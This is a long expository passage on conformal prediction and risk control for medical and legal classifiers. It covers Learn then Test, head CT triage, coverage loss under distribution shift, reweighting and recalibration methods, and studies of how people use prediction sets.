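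The expected loss for a new case is then at most α. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the extra term accounts for the new case, which might have the worst possible loss. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

To limit the event-release rate, the developer calibrates on sick patients only and assigns a loss of 1 to each one released. With 199 sick calibration patients and a limit of 1%, the condition is (released + 1)/200 ≤ 0.01, so the chosen setting may release at most one of them. Calibrating on all patients would give a much weaker guarantee because, as with marginal coverage, all the errors could occur among sick patients.

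In the researchers' medical example, a model marks the pixels that show a polyp in an image of the gut, and the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels it misses. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10% on the average loss. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average loss was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The choice of loss still needs thought, because an average of 10% could mean that the model misses the edges of every polyp or that it misses one polyp in ten entirely.

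The method requires a loss that more caution can't increase, which rules out the share of released patients who are sick. Suppose a rule releases 100 patients, two of them sick. A stricter rule might release only 50 and still include both, which doubles the share from 2% to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this, the method can fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on the stability of the calibration algorithm. The algorithm is stable when more caution can't increase the loss, and it may be stable for some other losses too.

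Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) measured the effect of this on a model that checks whether a surgeon has exposed the anatomy clearly enough to proceed safely. The researchers calibrated the model so that each group of videos met its limit in expectation. When they resampled the calibration data, the resulting system exceeded at least one limit 19% to 32% of the time.

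### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee about the particular system that the hospital gets. The user chooses a limit α on the error rate and a small probability δ (delta) of exceeding it. For each candidate threshold, the method uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true error rate is above α, and keeps the threshold if the test rejects that hypothesis. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps has a true error rate of α or less.

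Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5%, δ is 10%, and a threshold releases 100 calibration patients, two of whom are sick. The observed error rate is only 2%, but the threshold fails the test because a true error rate of 5% would produce two or fewer errors 12% of the time, which is more than δ. With one error, the probability would be 4%, and the threshold would pass.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds, but this makes each test much harder to pass. A better one is to start with the most cautious threshold, move to less cautious ones in an order fixed beforehand, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. This method works even if the error rate rises and falls from one threshold to the next, so it can limit the share of sick patients among those released.

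### Head CT triage at Massachusetts General Hospital

In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues applied Learn then Test to head CT scans. Their model was built to detect bleeding inside the skull, but it also picked up other serious abnormalities such as tumours. It gives each slice of a scan a probability, and a second step combines these into one number for the patient. The system applies two thresholds to this number instead of constructing a prediction set. It calls a scan positive above the upper threshold and negative below the lower one, and abstains in between.

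Each threshold has its own target, either for positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are right, or for negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative calls that are right. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the wrong calls on the calibration scans and computes the upper end of a binomial confidence interval, which is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that count. It accepts the threshold only if this upper end is at most 10% for a PPV target of 90%, or at most 5% for an NPV target of 95%. This is the same test as in the example of the 100 released patients, written as a confidence bound. To guarantee both targets jointly, the user can assign half of δ to each.

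With targets of 90% for PPV and 95% for NPV, the system abstained on 14% of scans and produced 8 false positives, or 5% of its positive calls. A single threshold with an NPV of 95% would have produced 233 false positives, or 45% of its positive calls, for a PPV of 55%.

The researchers note that more abstentions raise the PPV, but the system then flags fewer of the abnormal scans. If 233 false positives are 45% of the positive calls, there were about 518 such calls, of which 285 were correct. If the remaining 8 false positives are 5% of the positive calls, there were about 160, of which 152 were correct. The system therefore also stopped flagging over 100 scans with real abnormalities. Presumably it abstained on some of them, which a radiologist then reads in the ordinary order, and others may have received a negative call.

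The team's larger collection had 9,122 scans. Software extracted their labels from the radiologists' written reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked the labels. The smaller collection had 827 scans, and a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience closely examined every one. The team calibrated on part of the larger collection. PPV and NPV both met their targets on the rest of that collection, but only PPV did on the smaller, better-labelled one.

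Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Radiologists miss some abnormalities in routine work, so the larger collection records some abnormal scans as normal. Suppose the system calls 1,000 scans negative and 60 of them are abnormal, but the reports list only 40. The measured NPV is then 96%, but the true NPV is 94%. Calibration counts only the recorded errors, so it accepts a threshold that is too lenient. The better labels in the smaller collection revealed the missed abnormalities.

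Recalibration on local scans had a clear advantage over the rule the hospital's expert designed by hand. Under that rule, a scan was positive if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more. The rule's PPV was 92% on the smaller collection and 70% on the larger one, and it came with no method for adjusting it to new patients.

An NPV of 95% is a very weak safety limit. The researchers suggest that patients with negative calls "can be prepared for discharge", but at 95%, 50 of every 1,000 such patients have a serious abnormality. In an emergency department where 5% of scans are abnormal, a system could reach that NPV by calling every scan negative.

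### Guarantees for the patients a system selects

Another group of methods corrects for the selection. Jin and Ren calibrate only on cases that the system would also have selected if they had been the new patient. The new patient is exchangeable with these cases, so the ranking argument works again. Coverage then holds among selected patients, whether the system selects them for high risk or for small prediction sets.

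StratCP, the method in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, combines two such guarantees. It first selects patients for immediate action and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected. The remaining patients are harder cases than average, so it calibrates their prediction sets only on calibration patients it would also have deferred. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) has a similar design, with one threshold for accepting a case and another for the size of its set.

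Zitnik Lab compared StratCP with ordinary conformal prediction, treating singletons as confident calls. In one task, the methods had to detect a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps to classify brain tumours, from microscope slides. With an error limit of 5%, 4.6% of StratCP's mutation calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% of the singletons. The singletons stayed within the limit in a task with 39 eye conditions, where their error rate was 4.0%. StratCP's was 4.8%, but it could act on more patients (119 instead of 98 on average). In a third task, predicting which patients with a brain tumour would survive at least 18 months, the ordinary method selected only two patients on average and StratCP selected 37.

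A version for models that read health records, also called *Act or Defer*, sets a separate limit for each class, and its largest reported gains are for rarer and more serious classes. Prospective trials were still future work when Jin, Moon and Zitnik presented the method in the poster *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*. The poster's claim of "per-patient error control" is overstated, because a false discovery rate is an average over the selected patients, just as coverage is an average over all patients.

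The false discovery rate also does not protect sick patients whom the system never selects for treatment. If the action is an operation, a 5% cap limits the share of operations that are unnecessary, and the system can meet it by operating on very few people. If the action is release, the same cap amounts to an NPV of at least 95%.

### What the methods still assume

All these methods need calibration cases that represent future patients. Conformal risk control and StratCP assume exchangeability, and Learn then Test assumes independent draws from one population. They also rely on the recorded labels being correct, which is how the head CT system missed its target. The developer must fix the candidate rules before looking at the calibration results, because adding new candidates after the first ones fail invalidates the guarantee.

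### Choosing a limit when a miss costs more than a review

A single error level counts every miss equally, so the developer has to account for differences in harm separately. Suppose that missing a hemorrhage does as much harm as r unnecessary reviews, and that a review would find it. Releasing a patient whose probability of hemorrhage is p then does as much harm, on average, as p × r unnecessary reviews, and it saves one review, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 1/r.

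An NPV of 95% is therefore defensible only if a missed hemorrhage is no worse than 20 extra readings of a scan, and few doctors would accept that. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 extra readings, the limit on missed hemorrhages is 0.1% of released patients. The average can meet this limit even when some patients' risk exceeds it. If 900 of the released patients have a risk of 0.05% and the other 100 have a risk of 0.55%, the average is 0.1%, but the system should have sent those 100 to a doctor.

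The limit also needs a denominator. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish a budget for the total harm over all cases from a limit on the average harm per case in which the system acts. They recommend the first when the budget is fixed and the second when only low-risk cases should go through. A total budget of 1% allows ten misses in 1,000 patients, even if the system releases only 20 people and half of them are sick. For hemorrhage, I would add a limit on the event-release rate, because neither of the other two limits the chance that a person with a hemorrhage is sent home. This rate is also easy to explain, since in a hospital that sees 500 hemorrhages a year, a rate of 1% means that five people with a hemorrhage are sent home.

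*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) shows how a developer can combine unequal losses with a separate limit of this kind. Five clinicians helped specify the decisions. For a patient with melanoma, routine follow-up has a loss of 10, a dermatology referral 4, a biopsy 1 and the urgent pathway 0. The method chooses prediction sets and actions using such losses and an additional penalty for harmful actions on patients likely to have a severe condition. It then uses separate data to test coverage and the rate of harmful actions among severe cases. Testing that rate separately matters because the average loss can be low even when there are many errors in a rare disease.

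On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the penalty cut the share of severe cases that received no action from 4.68% to 0.54%. But more people received care they didn't need, which tripled the average loss on the researchers' scale, from 0.39 for the system that minimised it to 1.18. Choosing the safest action for everyone would have raised it to 2.94. Either the scale understates the harm of a missed case, or the limit is stricter than that harm justifies. A hospital should settle which before adopting the scale and the limit.

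Verifying a strict limit also requires many severe cases. In one run on the X-rays, the error rate on test data was 0.50%, but with 366 severe cases in the safety data the upper bound was 4.69%, so Li and Yu could certify a limit of 5% but not 1%. For squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, they had 42 cases and no errors. The upper bound was still 21.6%, partly because they were testing many rules at once, so they could not certify even the 5% limit. Testing a single rule with 95% confidence would take 299 hemorrhages without a release to support a limit of 1%, and almost 3,000 to support 0.1%. If 5% of scans show a hemorrhage, collecting 3,000 would take about 60,000 scans.

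## What happens when patients, equipment or laws change?

A hospital can take years to collect the 60,000 head scans needed to verify a strict limit, and it may replace its scanner in the meantime. The limit would then apply only to the old scanner's images, because every guarantee described so far assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call a difference between the two a distribution shift. The type of shift determines how much it reduces coverage and whether a developer can correct for it.

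### Three kinds of shift

| | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The chance of each label for a given input | A new scanner produces different colours | Lawyers adopt a new style of pleading |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What cases with a given label look like | An outbreak makes a disease more common | Prosecutors stop charging minor drug possession |
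| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and labels | Possibly the inputs | A new treatment saves patients whose scans used to predict death | An amended statute turns some felonies into misdemeanours |

Label shift lowers overall coverage when classes with worse coverage become more common. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 99% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones. If 5% of patients are sick, overall coverage is about 95%. If an outbreak raises that share to 30%, overall coverage falls to about 75%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

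Concept shift can happen without any change in the inputs. Suppose a classifier reads police files and predicts whether a theft is a felony, and the legislature raises the minimum value for a felony from $1,000 to $2,000. If 15% of thefts fall between the two amounts and their prediction sets contain only "felony", all those sets are now wrong. Coverage falls from 95% to 80%, even though the files look the same as before.

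Real changes often combine these types. A new scanner causes pure covariate shift only if a given image still indicates the same diagnosis. If a shade that indicated cancer on the old scanner is normal on the new one, the relation between images and labels has changed too.

### Measured losses of coverage

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The target coverage was 90%. On patients held back from the same dataset, coverage was 80% for one model and 92% to 98% for the other four. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, it was between 21% and 25% for all five.

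Two of the models still gave singletons to almost everyone. The logistic regression model gave one to all 97 patients, and 23 of these were correct. Labelling everyone ill would have produced the same result, since 23 patients had kidney disease. Because every set contained one label, a doctor could not have told from set size that most were wrong.

The two hospitals differed in several ways. In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The models also ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance, which is surprising because Eniolade derived the Boston diagnoses from creatinine, a blood measurement that was also one of the models' inputs. Part of the failure may come from how the study matched the two sets of records. Eniolade presents the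 Boston test as a stress test, and it is weak evidence of how much coverage a typical hospital would lose.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a larger natural experiment, although the data concern business orders. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks in predicting details of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from February to July, and tested them on later orders. With a 90% target, coverage for payment terms fell from 91% to 14%, while coverage for the sales office stayed at 99.9%. Coverage for the other six tasks fell by 8.5 to 72 percentage points. In a comparison using only data from 2018 and 2019, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller.

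Two of the three worst models got about half of their predictive information from the order's document number, which hardly ever recurs. Across 16 tasks from nine domains, models that depended heavily on a single input tended to lose more coverage. A hospital model that relies on a device number could have the same weakness. But the pattern was much weaker for other types of model than for the boosted decision trees Lee mainly used, and the sales-office model kept its coverage even though it depended heavily on one input. In the worst cases, the prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed, so the predictions would have looked more certain to a user.

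Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and calibrated it on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on new images from those clinics but fell short on images from two others. It also fell short when the researchers kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of the labels. These proportions matter because coverage can differ between classes. The researchers' skin-lesion classifier met the target overall, but its coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six classes, including melanoma. A specialist clinic that sees fewer moles and more melanomas would therefore have lower overall coverage.

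### Prostate biopsies from other laboratories

The early prostate study by Olsson and colleagues had more hopeful results. They trained their system on biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and used separate thresholds for benign and cancerous tissue, with α set at 0.001. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the sets missed one cancer, whereas the model without conformal prediction made 14 errors. But 22% of the sets contained both labels, so a pathologist would have to examine those biopsies.

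One error in 794 is an excellent result, but the study had too few calibration cases to guarantee it. A 99.9% guarantee for each label requires 999 calibration cases with that label. The researchers had 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies, enough to guarantee at most about 99.8% and 99.7%.

To isolate the effect of the scanner, the team scanned 449 slides on machines from two manufacturers, Aperio and Hamamatsu. They trained a version of the system only on Aperio images. Its coverage was valid on the 449 Aperio images, but on the Hamamatsu images it made more errors than allowed at every error level. The tissue and the pathologist's labels were identical, so the scanner must have caused the difference. Coverage also failed on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway. The researchers see a safety benefit in these results, because samples of 10 to 49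 slides were enough to detect that the new data differed.

The system returned both labels more often for unusual tissue. On 179 biopsies of rare types, 80% of the sets contained both labels, and errors fell from 44 to 3. Sending the ambiguous biopsies to a pathologist would have prevented most of the model's mistakes. Still, three errors in 179 is 1.7%, far above the 0.1% limit set by α, and all three occurred among only 36 single-label sets. The study was retrospective, so no patient's diagnosis depended on the system.

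### Weighting by inputs

For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a case with input x is the density ratio

w(x) = (how common x is among new cases) / (how common x was among calibration cases).

The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, which plays the same role as the "+1" in the ordinary formula.

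Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 60 and 20 are older, and a new clinic has the reverse proportions. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each older one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The calibration weights add up to 100, and a new older patient brings the total to 104. At α = 0.10, the threshold is the score at which the cumulative weight reaches 93.6. At α = 0.03, it would have to reach 100.9, but the calibration weights total only 100, so every older patient's set would contain every label. Without weights, 100 cases are enough for a finite threshold even at α = 0.01.

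A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is about 31 in this example. The 100 patients therefore determine the threshold only about as precisely as 31 patients from the new clinic would. Some guarantees about one particular calibration set weaken even faster. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everyone else. The rule of thumb gives only a modest loss in this case, but the paper points out that any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as it would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller.

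Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target. When they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal prediction had 82.2% coverage. Weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. In practice a developer doesn't know these ratios but can estimate them from unlabelled cases by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

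The wing data had only five inputs per case, and a medical image has far more. If a scanner leaves a recognisable pattern in every image, the second classifier can identify all the new images with certainty, so p is 1 and the weight is infinite. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the theory assumes any input the new site can produce could also have occurred among the calibration cases. When no calibration image resembles the new ones, the method has no relevant cases to give more weight to. Developers can make a system reject unfamiliar inputs, as some have done in sepsis prediction, but this doesn't restore coverage for the rejected patients.

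### Weighting by labels

For label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each calibration case by the new frequency of its label divided by the old frequency. If the hospital knows the new frequencies, coverage is again at least 1 − α. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest taking these frequencies from past years' patient records, which would not help in a sudden outbreak.

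A hospital can also estimate the frequencies from unlabelled patients. Suppose 10% of patients were sick at the time of calibration, and the classifier's top answer was "sick" for 80% of them and for 10% of healthy patients. It therefore called 17% of all patients sick. During an outbreak this rises to 31%. If q is the new share of sick patients, then

0.80q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.31,

so q is 30%. Sick calibration patients get a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3 and healthy ones a weight of 0.70/0.90 = 0.78.

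Podkopaev and Ramdas found that ordinary prediction sets lost coverage when label frequencies changed, both in a simulation and on wine-quality data. Weighting with the true frequencies restored coverage, and weighting with estimated frequencies did slightly less well on the wine data. The guarantee for estimated weights holds only in the limit of large samples.

The estimate also requires each label to have a distinct pattern of inputs. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, states this condition as linear independence of the labels' input distributions. If patients with one disease look like a mixture of patients with two others, different disease frequencies can produce the same distribution of inputs, and the true frequencies cannot be identified from any amount of unlabelled data.

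Label shift also assumes that sick patients look the same as before. An outbreak can violate this if worried people come to the clinic earlier, with milder symptoms. In law, dropping all possession charges doesn't change burglary cases, but charging more minor thefts as felonies changes what a typical felony looks like.

Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis removes the need to estimate how common each one is. If every class has at least 95% coverage, so does any mixture of the classes. As described earlier, this method produces larger sets and needs more calibration cases for rare diseases. It also fails if sick patients start to look different. Correcting the model's predicted risks for a new prevalence is a different step, and in the lung cancer audit it did not stop the system from releasing patients who later died.

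### A bound on the loss

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, a 2022 paper by Barber and colleagues, limits how much coverage a shift can cost without assuming a particular kind of shift. In the simplest case, all calibration cases come from one population and all new cases from another. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. "The score is below the threshold" is one such event, so its probability can fall by at most d.

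In the theft example, the amended statute moves 15% of cases from low scores to high ones, so d is 0.15. With a 95% target, the bound is 80%, which is exactly the coverage that remains. But computing d requires the scores of new cases, and a score depends on the true label. A hospital without labels therefore can't measure the shift, though it can calculate how much coverage a shift of a given size could remove.

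The method also lets a developer give recent calibration cases more weight, using weights fixed in advance. This helps with gradual drift, such as slow changes in a clinic's patients. It can't help on the day a statute takes effect, because even the most recent calibration cases fall under the old law.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level after every case instead of modelling the shift. If α is the target, αₜ the level in use for case t, and errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the next level is

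αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ (gamma) controls how fast the system reacts. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level stays stable when there are nine hits for every miss, which is the target rate.

The long-run error rate approaches α for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary has chosen. Starting from α₁ = 0.10 with this step size, the average error rate after T cases is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. A small clinic might use the system for years before the bound was tight enough to be useful. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes set sizes fluctuate more. In their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès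 note that γ should match the speed of the shift, which the user seldom knows.

"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" tests its method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, where the true value is known the next day. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal prediction failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version kept its coverage close to 90%. Medicine and law rarely provide such quick feedback. A biopsy result takes days, and a court that predicts reoffending within two years must wait two years to check the prediction. Patients whom a system releases without review may never get a verified diagnosis, so the method could not adjust for the system's errors on them.

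Even with immediate labels, the adaptive method can restore coverage by making the sets very large. In Lee's three worst tasks, it raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points. In one of those tasks, the sets then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels. The method also guarantees coverage only on average over time, so the misses can still fall mainly on one disease or group of people.

### Recalibration on local cases

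The most direct remedy is to compute a new threshold from labelled cases at the new site. If these cases are exchangeable with the site's future patients, the original proof applies again, whatever kind of shift occurred. Mehrtens and colleagues did this with 1,000 images from the two clinics where their tumour detector had failed, and coverage returned to the target. With 1,000 independent calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula used earlier for 100 cases gives a standard deviation in coverage of about one percentage point.

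*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs with Monte Carlo* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence for recalibration than it first appears. The researchers trained a classifier on images from about 44 patients and applied it to 2,000 images from another collection. They recalibrated on 1,000 of these and measured coverage on the rest, and also tried the old threshold on all 2,000.

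| Target coverage | After local recalibration | With the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 79.7% |

The old threshold worked almost as well, so little coverage had been lost. The new collection came from healthy people and contained no leukaemia cells, and the researchers removed the labels that didn't occur in it. That made the task easier than the one a leukaemia clinic would face.

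In the reported results, the number of empty sets equals the number of misses at each of the three targets, so every singleton was correct. The model's top answer was wrong for 6% of the images, so those images would all have had to get empty sets or sets with several labels. This is possible, but another team should check it before a laboratory relies on it.

The number of patients matters as well as the number of images. The original calibration set in the blood cell study had 1,282 images from only about six patients. Cells from one person share the same stain and illness, so the images provide much less information about future patients than 1,282 independent cases would.

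Recalibration doesn't improve the model either. In the kidney study, the models could barely distinguish sick patients from healthy ones in Boston. A model that couldn't distinguish them at all could reach 76% coverage by returning only "healthy" for everyone. To reach 90%, it would have to return both labels for at least 58% of patients. Its errors would then all be among sick patients, 42% of whom would get a set containing only "healthy". Retraining may help in such cases, but Lee got mixed results from retraining every quarter. Coverage rose by 19 percentage points in one of the worst tasks and from zero to 2% in another.

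### Which shifts require new labels

Unlabelled cases are enough to correct a pure covariate shift if the old and new inputs overlap, and a pure label shift if each label has its own recognisable pattern. They can't reveal which of the two has occurred. In the outbreak example, the classifier called 17% of patients sick before the change and 31% after it. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | Share of all patients who are sick | Share of those called sick who are sick |
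|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the disease became more common | 30% | 77% |
| Covariate shift: more patients have suspicious-looking images, which mean the same as before | 16% | 47% |
| Concept shift: a new scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious | 10% | 26% |

The hospital would need different weights for the first two explanations, and neither set would be right for the third. Verifying the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients whom the classifier called sick would show which explanation is right, because the expected number who are actually sick is 77, 47 or 26, depending on the explanation. A sample of this size can identify the problem, but it is too small to set a threshold for a strict error level.

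Concept shift always requires new information about the labels, because the same inputs can now have different answers. Experts can sometimes supply this information without waiting for new cases. If a statute changes the minimum value for a felony, lawyers can relabel old theft files using the recorded value of the goods. Doctors can't relabel old patient records this way after a new treatment is introduced, because nobody knows which of those patients it would have saved. A model that predicts death within 24 months can't have a representative calibration set for the new treatment until the first patients to receive it have been followed for 24 months.

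## Do people decide better when they are given prediction sets?

Recalibration can restore coverage, but when a set has several labels, someone still has to choose one. Researchers often rely on that person to catch the classifier's mistakes. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which tests classifiers for breast and lung cancer, counts a misclassified case as "rescued" if the prediction set still contained the true label, as it did in 79.7% of misclassified cases. That figure doesn't measure how often a pathologist would choose the true label from the set. In the other 20.3%, the pathologist would have to think of a label that isn't listed.

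In their work on plant species, Ding and colleagues simulate two extreme users. An expert always recognises the true label if the set contains it, and a guesser picks a label from the set at random. With 95% coverage and five labels in every set, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 19%. Only experiments with people can show where real users fall between these extremes.

### Why the best use of a set is undefined

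Suppose that sending home a patient with melanoma does 100 units of harm, sending home a patient with a benign mole does none, and a biopsy does 2 units of harm to either. A doctor who wants to minimise average harm should order a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is above 2%. The doctor can make this decision with a calibrated probability, but not with the set "melanoma or benign mole", which doesn't rank its members or give a probability for either. Hullman and colleagues therefore argue that the best use of a set is undefined for such a doctor. The doctor would need to know how often patients who receive exactly this set have melanoma, which the coverage guarantee doesn't provide.

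People may interpret the same prediction set in different ways. Suppose diagnoses A, B and C start with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set contains only B and C. A doctor who uses the set to check an earlier judgement might split 95% between B and C in their original proportions, giving B 63% and C 32%. Another might ignore A and treat B and C as equally likely. A third might ignore probabilities and prepare for whichever of B and C is more dangerous. The coverage guarantee doesn't justify the first two doctors' probabilities, and the first doctor also makes the common mistake of treating 95% coverage as the probability that this patient's set contains the correct diagnosis.

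A developer can rank the labels or display the model's probabilities, but the doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as a change in the mole over the past month. The coverage figure doesn't reflect this information. Where the doctor has nothing to add, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to give the best decisions, although a hospital may still want a doctor involved for liability reasons. The case for human review therefore depends largely on what the reviewer knows beyond the model's inputs.

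### Guarding against the worst case

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), published a month before this critique by Hullman and colleagues, describes a decision maker for whom prediction sets are the right tool. This person wants a guarantee that the outcome will be at least as good as some stated level with probability at least 1 − α, and wants that level to be as high as possible on average.

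Kiyani and colleagues prove that a well-designed prediction set and a simple rule are enough to achieve this. For each action, the decision maker finds the worst outcome possible under the labels in the set, and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the set is "melanoma or benign mole", sending the patient home could do 100 units of harm and a biopsy at most 2, so the doctor orders the biopsy. The rule doesn't require a ranking of the labels, but it requires a number for the harm or benefit of every outcome. Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may be reasonable in some medical decisions.

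Like marginal coverage, the guarantee does not limit the harm in the remaining α of cases. Suppose that 3% of patients have melanoma, α is 0.05, and a clinic sends everyone home. Then 97% of patients come to no harm, which is more than the required 95%, and no policy can guarantee a better outcome than no harm. The clinic's policy is therefore optimal by this criterion, even though every patient with melanoma goes untreated.

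*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee. Such a distribution can give some probability to labels outside the sets, so the harm from omitting them counts too. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) questions another assumption of the earlier theory, that the true label doesn't depend on the action. That assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a patient's survival can depend on the treatment, and reoffending can depend on supervision. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because people rarely want a prediction for its own sake and instead want to control how its errors affect a decision.

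### Conformal sets compared with fixed lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial with 450 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The three tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, and classify a name in a sentence, for example as a person or a place. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to the same coverage as the three-label lists and told participants the coverage, but did not show them rankings or probabilities.

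| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Average size of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in accuracy over three-label lists (d) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gain in accuracy over no help (d) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

The effect size d is the difference between two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation among participants. All six gains were statistically significant. Prediction sets didn't consistently make participants faster, so a hospital shouldn't assume that they will save staff time.

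The conformal sets were smaller than the three-label lists and also varied in size, and the trial can't fully separate these two advantages. Single-label sets helped most. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with larger conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label. Accuracy with the three-label lists was 55.4%.

For emotions and names, the model's top answer was more accurate than people's answers with any kind of help. Hullman and colleagues expect this when people have no information beyond what the model has. The participants saw the same photograph or text as the model, and saw the photograph only briefly, so the trial didn't test the main reason for involving a doctor, which is that the doctor may have information the model lacks.

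People chose a label from the conformal set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the correct one, for example 92% of the time when labeling emotions. This doesn't show that they chose a label outside the set when the correct one was missing, so their trust may be less well judged than it looks. They also saw the correct answer after every case, which could help them learn when to trust the model, but doctors rarely get feedback that quickly.

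### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, studied a harder choice, with 1,000 possible labels. They divided 600 people equally between four displays: no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% target, sorted by the model's confidence. The first two lists came with softmax scores. Each person labelled 16 images, of which 12 had severe artificial blur, snow or frost, unlike anything in the calibration set. These are the estimated accuracies for four kinds of image:

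| Images | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted, hard for the model, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy for the model | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Conformal sets helped most on hard images, where the other displays often lacked the true label. On hard corrupted images, the sets contained the true label 90% of the time, compared with 60% or 20% for the top ten answers. On easy images, the extra labels seem to have hindered people. On hard uncorrupted images where the sets were larger, averaging about 51 labels, accuracy with conformal sets was only 52.8%.

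On the hard corrupted images, seeing conformal sets raised people's accuracy when the sets were smaller but made no difference when they were larger. Without help, people were right on 23.6% of the images with smaller sets and 52.2% of those with larger sets. On both groups of images, people who saw only the model's top answer did worse than people with no help, which suggests that some of them followed the model's wrong answers.

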